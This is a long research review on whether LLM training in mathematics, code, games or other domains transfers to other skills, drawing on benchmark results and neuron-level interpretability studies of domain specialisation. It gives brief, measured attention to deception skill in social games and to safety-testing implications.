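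Yang and colleagues also found that mathematics training raised the model's score on GPQA, the test of graduate-level science, from 10.7 to 19.6. GPQA offers four options per question, so guessing at random would score 25 on average.

One way to separate learning from elicitation is to allow many attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is

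1 − (1 − p)^N.

A 5% chance per attempt becomes 56% over 16 attempts. If training raises the score on the first attempt but not the number of problems the model can solve in a thousand attempts, it has mostly made existing skills more reliable. (The method is no use on multiple-choice tests, where enough guesses will find every answer.)

Another check is to train a model with placebo rewards, which don't favor correct answers. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which models improved at reasoning after training with random rewards or with rewards for wrong answers. The improvement was often large in Qwen models and much smaller in other model families. Many experiments on transfer use Qwen models, and few include a placebo.

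### Mathematics, programming and science

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics. They trained one with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer. They trained the other to imitate a larger model's written reasoning on the same problems, using only the solutions that ended in the right answer.

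| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

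Both copies became far better at competition mathematics, and by similar amounts, but one improved at programming and the other got worse. If both skills depended on a single ability, similar gains in mathematics should have brought similar gains in programming. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 20 models that other teams had trained for reasoning. The training method predicted transfer better than the model's size or design did.

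They suggest that imitation disturbs the network more than reinforcement learning does. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives and makes the successful ones more likely, whereas imitation trains the model to reproduce another model's wording. After reinforcement learning, the words whose ranking changed most in mathematical answers were logical ones such as "But" and "So". After imitation, many words irrelevant to the task also changed rank.

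Some of the damage from imitation may be superficial. HaluEval's questions are yes-or-no, so a model that had lost only its ability to spot invented facts would still get about half right. A score of 2.3 suggests that the grader could rarely find a usable answer.

The gains raise the same doubt. Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index: the average percentage gain on other tests, divided by the average percentage gain in mathematics. For the reinforcement-learning copy and four other reasoning tests, the index is about 80%, which looks like nearly complete transfer. But almost nine-tenths of that gain comes from the planning test, with its starting score of 10.7. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the same untrained model on planning, it scored 54.3. With that starting score, the index would be about 14%. (The average of 60.0 that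 Huan and colleagues print for this copy's four scores is also too high, since the scores average 51.0.)

The gain in programming is better supported, because both teams measured nearly the same starting point. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on the earlier study's mathematics problems raised the LiveCodeBench score from 29.4 to 35.3. They also gave the same training to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google.

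| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling other software) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

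On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, the two models moved in opposite directions. Some of these differences are too small to mean much. The comparison is also uneven, because Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and had less to gain from elicitation. It improved by only two points on MATH500, so there was less new skill to transfer. But less learning can't explain why Gemma's score for using software tools rose by nine points while Qwen's fell by eight.

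Mathematics training also made Qwen worse at deciding which requests to refuse. Its accuracy on one safety test fell from 74.0 to 66.3, a mild case of narrow training changing a model's behavior in other areas.

### Training as a change of strategy

To explain these mixed results, Cheng, Huang and colleagues divide problem-solving into two steps, choosing a strategy and carrying it out. For a problem x, the chance that a model uses strategy z and gives answer y is

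π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) · π(y | x, z).

In their account, reinforcement learning on mathematics makes the strategies that work there more likely, and the preference spreads to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. With a single training problem x and a new problem x′, the new chance of choosing z is proportional to

π_old(z | x′) · [π_new(z | x) / π_old(z | x)]^c,

where c measures how much the model's representations of the two problems overlap. If c is 0, training on x changes nothing for x′.

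Suppose a model either splits a problem into cases or recalls a similar example. Training on one problem raises its chance of splitting that problem from 25% to 75%, which multiplies the chance of splitting by 3 and the chance of recalling by 1/3. If the overlap with a new problem is 0.5, the multipliers there are √3 and 1/√3, so a model that used the two strategies equally often will now choose splitting 75% of the time. If only one of the strategies can solve the new problem, and it works on 60% of tries, success rises from 30% to 45% when that strategy is splitting and falls from 30% to 15% when it is recall.

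The same training can therefore help or harm, depending on what the new task requires. The result also depends on which strategies the model already tended to use, which could be why Qwen and Gemma differed. On this account, imitation is riskier because it reinforces only the strategy in each demonstration, whereas reinforcement learning rewards every strategy that reaches the right answer.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues looked for such a shift in Qwen's written reasoning. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training, and used a language model to sort the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the model used three methods before training, including binary search, which repeatedly halves the range left to search. After training, all 16 answers used binary search.

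About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that had not appeared in the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these methods may be new, but a method that the untrained model used 5% of the time would still have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

When the models could make many attempts at each problem, training worsened results on one test and improved them on another. On the AIME 2024 competition, training raised the single-attempt score from 15.7 to 33.5 but lowered the share of problems that Qwen solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 90% to 83%, a loss of two of the 30 problems. On BoxNet, a planning task that Qwen nearly always failed, mathematics training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Even there, Qwen may not have learned a new strategy, since it could have had the strategy before training but used it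 too rarely to appear in 1,024 attempts.

The account fits the evidence well, but it could fit almost any result. Nobody has measured overlap and the required strategies in advance and then predicted which skills would improve. The account also assumes that all domains draw on one library of strategies, which is close to what the general-ability and separate-capabilities views disagree about. If that assumption holds, mathematics and programming share problem-solving strategies and may share little else, which would fit the joint-growth view best.

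### Domains that gain and domains that do not

Cheng, Hao and colleagues assembled Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six domains. To test transfer, they trained copies of two Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other domains. They hardly improved at logic puzzles, questions about tables, or simulation (working out what a short program will do without running it) unless they were trained on the same kind of problem.

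The researchers suggest that pre-training explains the difference. Web text contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so a little practice at reasoning on any subject brings out what the model has absorbed. It contains fewer logic grids, so the model still has to learn how to solve them. The researchers tried to rule out formatting as the cause by continuing each training run until progress stopped and by repeating the experiment on a larger model that was better at following instructions.

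Difficulty also mattered within domains. Training in other domains improved scores on easy programming tests but barely changed scores on hard ones, which matter more for safety. Compared with training on a mixture, training on harder mathematics problems raised the AIME score from 15.8 to 21.7 but lowered the score on HumanEval, a test of short programs, from 82.3 to 73.1. Domain labels therefore hide large differences between easy and hard tasks.

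Yang and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. Training on puzzles about liars raised scores on those puzzles by 77 points, while training on mathematics raised them by nine. They also trained models on two domains in succession, which tests mutualism, the theory that skills help each other develop. If it is right, a model already trained on mathematics should learn science faster. Models trained on mathematics first reached 40.8 in science, compared with 38.3 for models trained on science alone. But models trained on science first ended up five points worse at mathematics, and their science score fell to 25.4 after the mathematics training.

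Pre-training experiments are much more expensive, but they show how skills first form. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models from scratch on text drawn from a 10-trillion-token collection. They removed either the mathematics or the "pure code" (programs without comments or explanations) and replaced it with more of the remaining data.

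In this experiment, models trained with pure code scored 14% lower on mathematics than models trained without it (percentages are relative to the other model's score), although many developers believe that code improves models' reasoning in general. The models trained with code did about as well at school arithmetic but 23% worse on the harder MATH benchmark. Mathematics text raised scores on the programming contest Codeforces by 37% but lowered scores by 17% on a test of predicting what programs do.

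The experiment fixed the total amount of training text, so a model trained on less code was trained on more mathematics. The results therefore show which text is more useful when the total is limited, and these losses don't prove that mathematics and code interfere with each other inside the network. A developer who can train on more text may be able to avoid the trade-off.

Zhao and colleagues think that earlier studies credited code with benefits that came from text setting out an argument in explicit steps. They trained a program to recognise code-like structure and used it to select mathematical text with the same structure. Replacing part of the ordinary mathematics with this text raised scores on MATH by 23% and lowered programming scores by only about 1%. The useful ingredient was therefore common to code and mathematics, much as Thomson's small shared elements would be.

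### Reading other minds

Mathematics, programming and science are all technical, so transfer among them can't show whether technical training improves social competence. The closest evidence comes from reasoning models, whose reinforcement learning concentrates on mathematics and code. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared such models with their non-reasoning counterparts on three tests of theory of mind.

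| Test | DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 0.694 | 0.549 | 0.558 | 0.481 |
| ToMATO (conversations) | 0.782 | 0.749 | 0.705 | 0.648 |
| ToMBench (many mental states) | 0.763 | 0.801 | 0.674 | 0.729 |

The reasoning models did better in every comparison on ToMBench, worse in every one on ToMATO, and had mixed results on HiToM. HiToM's hardest questions have four layers of belief, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carl thinks Dora thinks the keys are. Gong and colleagues conclude that progress in formal reasoning doesn't fully carry over to social reasoning. They found that wrong answers tended to be long, and that the HiToM score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 0.838 to 0.693 when they set it to reason for longer.

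But a limit on response length could have caused much of this. Gong and colleagues capped each response at 2,048 tokens (roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English) wherever they could. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at exactly that length, so it may not have finished many of those answers. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 0.481 to 0.706, well above its score with reasoning turned off.

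De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that reasoning improved the performance of Anthropic's model Claude on theory-of-mind questions. They made small changes to simple, classic theory-of-mind stories to mislead a model that relies on the classic versions. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With its reasoning turned off, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box held shoes. When asked why, it corrected itself. On 14 such questions, Claude scored 10 out of 14 points with reasoning and 7 without.

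Both versions of Claude scored zero on four of the 14 questions, and the other models did little better. In one of these questions, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest. This is presumably wrong, because Adu would see at once that the flower was gone. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable on questions they are able to answer, but does not give them a new kind of social understanding.

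Reliability alone can make a large difference to test scores. One benchmark gives credit only if a model correctly answers every question of a given type about a story. With five such questions, a model that is right 95% of the time gets full credit on 77% of stories, while a model that is right 85% of the time gets full credit on only 44%. The gap between reasoning and ordinary models was widest on this benchmark.

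The two studies therefore seem to conflict mostly because of how the researchers ran the tests. Neither is a clean test of transfer. Qwen3-8B and Claude use the same network whether reasoning is on or off, so comparing the two modes measures the effect of longer reasoning, not of training on mathematics. The comparison between DeepSeek's two models is closer to a training experiment, since both started from the same base model. R1's results were mixed even before allowing for unfinished answers. All the tests also measure how well a model tracks what characters know, which is a small part of social competence.

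### Games and negotiation

Researchers have also used games to test transfer in the other direction, from strategic skill to mathematics. In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Base play against itself at noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and a simple negotiation game. The training included no mathematics, but the model's average on eight benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and science, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4.

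Models that had already learned to follow instructions or reason gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.9 to 25.9, and a model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rose from 60.4 to 61.8. Much of the larger gain was therefore probably elicitation. Liu and colleagues' results on another test game, a dice game against a Google model, support this. Before training, the base model won 0.2% of its matches, so few that it must usually have failed to play properly. After training on any one of the three games, it won about 98%.

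Elicitation probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. The model got no better when it trained against an opponent that moved at random, which served as a rough placebo. Liu and colleagues also used another model to label the habits in the trained model's written reasoning. Late in training, the trained model worked case by case in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. Strategy reweighting would predict this pattern, because splitting into cases is useful in many mathematics problems and expected values are useful in few. However, a mathematics model may well split problems into cases without any training on poker.

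Other experiments also found that games can help with technical tasks. *MARO* (2026) reports that training models through social interaction with one another typically raised scores in mathematics and instruction-following by 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points, with smaller gains in factual knowledge. *Stratagem* (2026) reports that training on three text-based games improved mathematics, general reasoning and programming, but warns that a model can also win by learning rules such as "King beats Queen", which are useless outside the game.

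Transfer to games looks weaker. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on one category of puzzle at a time. Training on games raised its algebra score from 23.8 to 45.6, but training on algebra raised its games score only from 8.4 to 9.2, and training on logic lowered it to 7.6. Games were also the hardest category to learn. Even after training on other games, the model's score on a game it had not practised rose only from 0 to 3.3.

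Those games are mostly single-player puzzles, so they test planning more than strategic competence. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used games with opponents. In Werewolves, for example, a few players secretly belong to one team, and the majority have to identify them through discussion and votes. Qwen3-4B's win rate against a much larger model rose from 33% to 81% after it was trained on three games of this kind.

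The model's win rate rose from 39% to 54% on three similar games that it had not practised. But when He and colleagues repeated the training, the win rate on the new games reached 51% and then fell back to 38%. Ten shorter runs averaged 46%. In a tournament of 17 social games, the trained model improved only at games with hidden roles. Models of two other sizes also got better at bargaining, but none improved significantly at bluffing games.

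Reinforcement learning also made the model better at catching liars, but not at lying, when it played an opponent it had never met. Its win rate on the majority side, which has to find the hidden players, rose from 41% to 57%, while its win rate on the hidden side stayed at 37.5%. Against the opponent it had trained with, it had become much better at hiding, so it had probably learned that opponent's weaknesses more than a general skill in deception.

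Experiments on negotiation gave similar results. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes training a small model in six settings, including price bargaining and dividing up goods. Skill transferred between settings, most strongly between those with a similar structure. Of the theory-of-mind skills, guessing the other side's next move best predicted a good deal. In a related result cited by He and colleagues, training small models on one kind of theory-of-mind question helped them with that kind but not when the structure of the task changed.

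In all these studies, transfer between tasks seems to depend more on shared structure than on shared subject. A model that learns to haggle over prices gets better at other kinds of haggling, and training on poker helps with mathematics problems that split into cases. None of these experiments trained a model on mathematics and then measured how well it negotiated or persuaded. That direction matters most for safety because developers train heavily on mathematics. All the experiments used small models, with at most 32 billion parameters. Larger models may transfer more, or they may transfer less because they have little latent ability left for training to elicit.

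### Chess, music and far transfer

Psychologists have asked for more than a century whether practice in one subject improves people's thinking in others. They distinguish near transfer, between similar skills, from far transfer, between skills with little in common. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined the results of many experiments on chess, music and memory training. Children who learned chess improved in mathematics and other school subjects by about a third of a standard deviation more than children who did not. For music, the benefit was about half as large.

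But these benefits of chess or music almost disappeared when the children in the comparison group also took up a new activity. Attention from a teacher, novelty and the expectation of improving probably explain most of the original advantage. AI experiments need a placebo too, and the nearest equivalent is training with random rewards or random opponents.

Sala and Gobet attribute the lack of far transfer to what experts learn. A chess master can look at a position from a real game for a few seconds and rebuild it from memory, but does little better than a beginner when the pieces are placed at random. Much of the master's skill consists of recognizing thousands of familiar patterns, which are of no use in algebra.

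People who do well on one test tend to do well on others (the positive manifold), even though training in one skill almost never improves unrelated skills (far transfer). The general factor in AI benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that training a model on one subject will improve its performance on another. The comparison with people is limited, because a base model has far more to gain from elicitation than a schoolchild who already knows how to sit a test. A few hundred steps of training can also change a whole network, while an hour of chess a week leaves most of a child's habits unchanged.

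### From mathematics to AI research

Some forecasts of AI progress depend on how far skill in mathematics carries over to other fields. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

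Developers can apply the methods that worked in mathematics directly to AI research, so progress there need not rely on transfer from mathematics. Much of AI research is writing programs and running experiments, and a computer can check whether a program works or whether a change made training faster. Evidence also suggests that mathematics training often helps with programming, at least in Qwen models, which would make the move to AI research a little easier.

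Other parts of research are harder to check, such as deciding which question is worth a month's work or noticing that a surprising result is a mistake. Developers can't easily reward these skills, so models would have to gain them through transfer or slower kinds of training. The experiments give little reason to expect that transfer by default, and even the leading models fell short of an employee's standard when Hong and colleagues tested them. The claim about every field by 2030 is even more doubtful, because it includes fields such as diplomacy and management, where success depends on people and feedback takes years.

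Safety testers would need different plans depending on why models improve. If models get better at AI research because developers train them for it, testers can get some warning from the developers' training plans, and persuasion may lag until somebody trains for that too. If models get better at AI research because training in mathematics has raised a general ability, persuasion and deception should be improving at the same time, even in models whose developers never set out to train either.

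## Whether different domains use the same parts of a network

Training experiments show whether practice in one domain changes performance in another, but they don't show why. Mathematics training might help with programming because both skills use the same neurons. Or it might teach the model to write out its steps, which would help with both skills even if they shared no neurons. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to identify the neurons each skill uses and compare them.

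### Finding the neurons behind a task

The direct way to test whether a neuron matters is to change its activation and see whether the model's answer changes. But Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, has about 1.8 million neurons, so testing them one at a time would take about 1.8 million runs per question. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation used in training to work out how to adjust each connection.

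The method needs a minimal pair, which is two inputs that are nearly identical but have different right answers. Han and colleagues illustrate it with "The keys on the table", which the model should continue with "are", and "The key on the table", which calls for "is". Each neuron gets the score

(activation on "keys" − activation on "key") × gradient,

where the gradient is how fast the model's preference for "are" over "is" rises as the neuron's activation rises.

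Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on "keys" and 0.5 on "key", and a gradient of 0.4 (the figures are invented). Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6, so giving it the activation from the singular sentence should weaken the preference for "are" by about 0.6. A neuron scores zero if it detects plurals but has no effect on the verb, because its gradient is zero, or if it affects the verb strongly but has the same activation on both sentences, because the difference is zero.

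The score is an estimate because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and the effect of a larger change may not be proportional. A common refinement is to average the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

Researchers can count how many of the top-scoring neurons for one task are also top-scoring for another. They can also ablate one task's neurons and test the model on the other task. The count alone is not enough, because a few shared neurons could account for most of the model's performance on both tasks or almost none of it.

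### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues applied this method to six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight of their tasks tested language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty tested formal reasoning, which covered arithmetic, logic and working out what a short program returns. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether a rubber duck floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which a model got both versions right.

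Each task's set was the top 0.1% of neurons, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. Overlap, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. If each set has 2,000 neurons, tasks in the same domain share about 457 of them and tasks in different domains share about 117.

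So even two tasks in the same domain share less than a quarter of their top neurons. The researchers' description of the neurons for different domains as "largely distinct" is fair, but tasks in different domains still share far more top neurons than chance would produce, since two random sets of 2,000 from 2 million neurons would have about two in common.

The ablation test changed the activations of the top neurons for one task while the model did another. It gave each neuron the activation it would have had on the alternative version of the question, which pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

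| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on the domain's tasks from ablating its own neurons | Loss on other domains' tasks from ablating its neurons | Loss on the domain's tasks from ablating other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
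| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language and reasoning show a clear double dissociation. In one demonstration, Qwen2.5-32B had to explain how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from a fresh one. It gave the right physics in broken grammar when its language neurons were disabled, and the wrong physics in good grammar when its physical-reasoning neurons were disabled.

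The parts of a model used for arithmetic, logic and code overlap considerably, although these tasks look different on the page. In the human brain, they also draw on one network. Technical competence therefore seems more unified inside these models than their capabilities as a whole. When a program sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

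### The weaker result for social reasoning

The results are weakest for social reasoning, the domain that matters most to whether technical and social competence are separate. Han and colleagues tested each comparison by shuffling the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times. For the overlap of social neurons, 1.7% of shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one. For the two social ablation comparisons, the figures were 7.4% and 14.6%, both above the usual 5% limit. All nine comparisons for the other three domains were within that limit.

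The ablation results are still consistent with the other results. In Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers repeated the test with three ways of disabling neurons, and five of the six social comparisons were significant. But the losses were small, at most 5.6 points. Averaged over the six models, ablating other domains' neurons lowered scores on social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half as much as ablating neurons from other social tasks did.

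One reason for the weak social result may be that the social tasks have little in common. They include inferring that someone who goes to the gym every day wants to exercise, working out who is whose boss, and judging whether it is appropriate to open a sibling's post. If these are separate skills, each with its own neurons, ablating the neurons for one would do little damage to the others. The weak result could then mean that social competence consists of separate skills, rather than that it uses the same neurons as mathematics.

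### How much depends on the method

The size of the effects depended heavily on how the researchers disabled the neurons. Giving a neuron its activation for a wrong answer pushes the model toward that answer, whereas replacing its activation with an average only removes information. In Qwen2.5-32B, using the average reduced the loss within formal reasoning from 32.9 points to 8.0, and within social reasoning from 5.6 to 1.9. The loss was still larger within each domain than outside it, where it averaged at most one point.

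The degree of separation between domains also depends on how many neurons are counted. With the top 0.05% of neurons, overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between them, but with the top 5% it was only 1.4 times. Ablating the top 5% in Qwen2.5-32B lowered performance by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points in other domains. Disabling any 5% of a network would probably cause some of that loss. Even so, the specialisation is concentrated in a small number of neurons, while different domains share many weaker contributors. This is roughly Thomson's model of small shared elements, with a few large elements added that are specific to each test.

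Han and colleagues also considered whether the pattern comes from the wording of the tasks. Social questions mention people and feelings, physical ones mention objects and materials, and neurons that respond to those words would look specialised even if they did no reasoning. As a control, they ran the same analysis on GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters. It got both versions right on 77% of the language pairs but only 3–9% of the reasoning pairs. The reasoning score was below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions.

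GPT-2's overlap within domains was 2.7 times its overlap between domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely distinguishable from chance. The separation between kinds of reasoning therefore appears only in models that can do the reasoning. But GPT-2 is about 200 times smaller than the smallest of the other models and probably represents the meanings of the questions less well, so this comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning ability from that of understanding the questions.

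Comparing the questions gives better evidence. When the tasks were grouped by similarity of wording, using four measures, the groups matched the four domains with a score of at most 0.39, half the score for neurons. But these measures cover only the questions, not the answers. Physical tasks end in words such as "floats" and social tasks in words such as "joyful", so neurons that only promote certain answers could explain part of the pattern. They are less likely to explain it in formal reasoning, where the answers range from numbers to "apple" and "win".

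### Blocks and neurons

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani appear to find the opposite. They studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they picked the 10% of the network's parts with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the parts picked for at least half of the examples.

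They did this twice, first with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts and then with individual neurons. They also used two attribution methods. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points, as described above, and RelP replaces the gradient with a different signal traced back from the answer.

| | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Parts per model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
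| Share of an example's top parts that belong to the task's circuit (EAP-IG, RelP) | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit rather than another task's (EAP-IG, RelP) | 0.7, 5.4 points | 29.4, 26.8 points |

In circuits made of attention heads and blocks, disabling the addition circuit lowers performance on a science test by almost the same amount as disabling the science circuit. Most of these heads and blocks recur across examples, but they do so for every task. For neurons, by contrast, disabling a task's own neurons lowers performance on it far more than disabling another task's, but few neurons recur from one example to the next.

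These results are compatible with those of Han and colleagues because a block contains thousands of neurons. Mistral-Small-24B, the smallest model in their study, has 40 MLP blocks with 32,768 neurons each, so a task's top 1,311 neurons average about 33 per block. Arithmetic could use 33 neurons in every block and social reasoning a different 33. Removing any block would then damage both, even though they share no neurons. The three reasoning domains do have their top neurons in the same middle and late layers.

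The low recurrence of neurons is harder to reconcile with neatly specialised parts. Li and Subramani found that only 4% of an example's neurons belong to the task's circuit, whereas Han and colleagues found that different tasks in a domain share 23% of theirs. These findings are compatible because the studies selected neurons differently. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all examples before choosing the top 0.1%, which favours neurons that matter often. Li and Subramani chose 10% of the neurons separately for each example, and 4% of that is about 0.4% of the network. Both studies therefore suggest that a task regularly uses a small core of neurons. Ablating this core reduced the small models' accuracy by about half, on top of the loss from ablating as many random neurons.

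Outside the core, the neurons used change from one example to the next. For arithmetic, this would make sense if models use many narrow rules instead of one procedure, as some research suggests. A "mathematics module" would then be a collection of these rules, and each problem would use only some of them. For example, one rule might apply to sums that end in 1 and another to sums just above 100, so 86 + 15 would use both and 47 + 12 would use neither.

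The attribution method also affects the result. For a single task, EAP-IG and RelP found circuits of heads and blocks with an overlap of only 0.23. When Li and Subramani used EAP-IG for two different tasks, the circuits had an overlap of 0.56. At this level, then, a circuit depends more on the attribution method than on the task.

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 parts, of which 14 were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that such blocks perform basic functions, such as storing facts and turning tokens into a form that later layers can use, but nobody has yet worked out what they contribute. A defender of the general-ability view could argue that the shared parts are the general ability, though they would also include any part that every task needs in order to recognise words.

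A more refined unit does not seem to solve the problem either. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis on one model using the fine-grained features that researchers extract from a network's activity. These features were about as task-specific as neurons and recurred only slightly more often. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) warns that some features that seem to represent reasoning may only track the words that tend to accompany it.

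The size of the unit also helps to explain why *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) found that groups of skills relying on similar parts of a model did not match categories such as memory, language and social cognition. The researchers divided Llama 2 models into weight matrices, each with millions of connections, and trimmed the models to find which matrices mattered for each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions. They linked skills to matrices by having ChatGPT list the skills that each question required.

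Bhandari and colleagues trained only the matrices linked to a group of skills. This did not clearly improve the model more than training the same number of randomly chosen matrices, and training all the matrices worked best. The result counts against the idea that a developer could improve one skill by training one region of a model. It is weak evidence about neurons, since a matrix could serve every skill and still contain specialised neurons. The skill labels are another limitation, because a label such as "reasoning" fits almost any exam question.

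### Running one task on another task's circuit

Ablation removes a circuit and measures the damage. Researchers can also do the reverse, keeping the circuit and replacing the activity everywhere else with activity from the alternative input. If m is the model's preference for the right answer when it is intact, m₀ its preference on the alternative input, and m_C its preference when only the circuit works normally, then the circuit's faithfulness is

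F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀).

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does the task as well as the whole model, and 0 means it contributes nothing. Cross-task faithfulness measures how well a circuit found for one task does another.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) used overlap and faithfulness to compare the circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as giving the plural of an invented word. The other five used language for something else, such as naming a capital city or remembering which box contains an apple. Each circuit consisted of connections between heads and blocks and was just large enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.85 on its own task.

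The overlap between circuits gave little sign of separate systems for form and use. The median overlap was 0.15 for pairs of tasks about form and 0.11 for pairs with one task about form and one about use. Even the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country overlapped by only 0.43. In Llama-3, the circuits for arithmetic and for choosing a year later than a given one did not overlap much, although both tasks involve numbers. All the circuits included every MLP block, a pattern the researchers call an "MLP backbone".

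The division was clearer when the researchers grouped tasks by faithfulness, meaning by which circuits could perform them. The tasks about form separated completely from the others, and the separation was stronger when the circuits were built from neurons or whole components instead of connections. But the circuit for one task about form typically recovered only 11% of the model's performance on another, compared with 1% or 5% when the two tasks came from different groups, depending on which group the circuit came from. The circuits are therefore specialised mainly for particular tasks and only secondarily for broad domains.

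In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) designed tasks that separate ability from vocabulary. Models calculated expressions written in numerals ("2 * 1 + 3") and in words ("two times one plus three"), answering in the same format. They also spelled out expressions without calculating them. The circuits for the two calculation tasks were relatively similar even though the tasks had no words in common, while calculating and spelling out the same expression produced different circuits. This makes it less likely that the specialisation Han and colleagues found in arithmetic comes only from the words used in the answers.

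Kisako and colleagues tested whether models use the same circuits for sentences and sums, which seemed likely because both have nested structure. They asked models which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first and which word heads the innermost phrase of "many students study". Neither task's circuit could do the other task. More surprisingly, the circuit for finding the first step of a sum did poorly at calculating, and the circuit for calculating did poorly at finding the first step. The models may not do sums step by step, which again suggests that they use a collection of narrow rules.

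Across the five models, language and arithmetic were largely separate. However, Kisako and colleagues warn that two mechanisms with little overlap aren't necessarily independent, because a few shared connections may be important to both.

### Separate neurons without encapsulation

At the level of neurons, this evidence favours specialised parts over a single mechanism that is mainly responsible for performance in every domain. If arithmetic and physical reasoning relied mainly on the same ability, disabling the most important neurons for one should have lowered scores on the other by more than a few points. The result is compatible with strong correlations between benchmarks, since developers can improve separate neurons at the same time.

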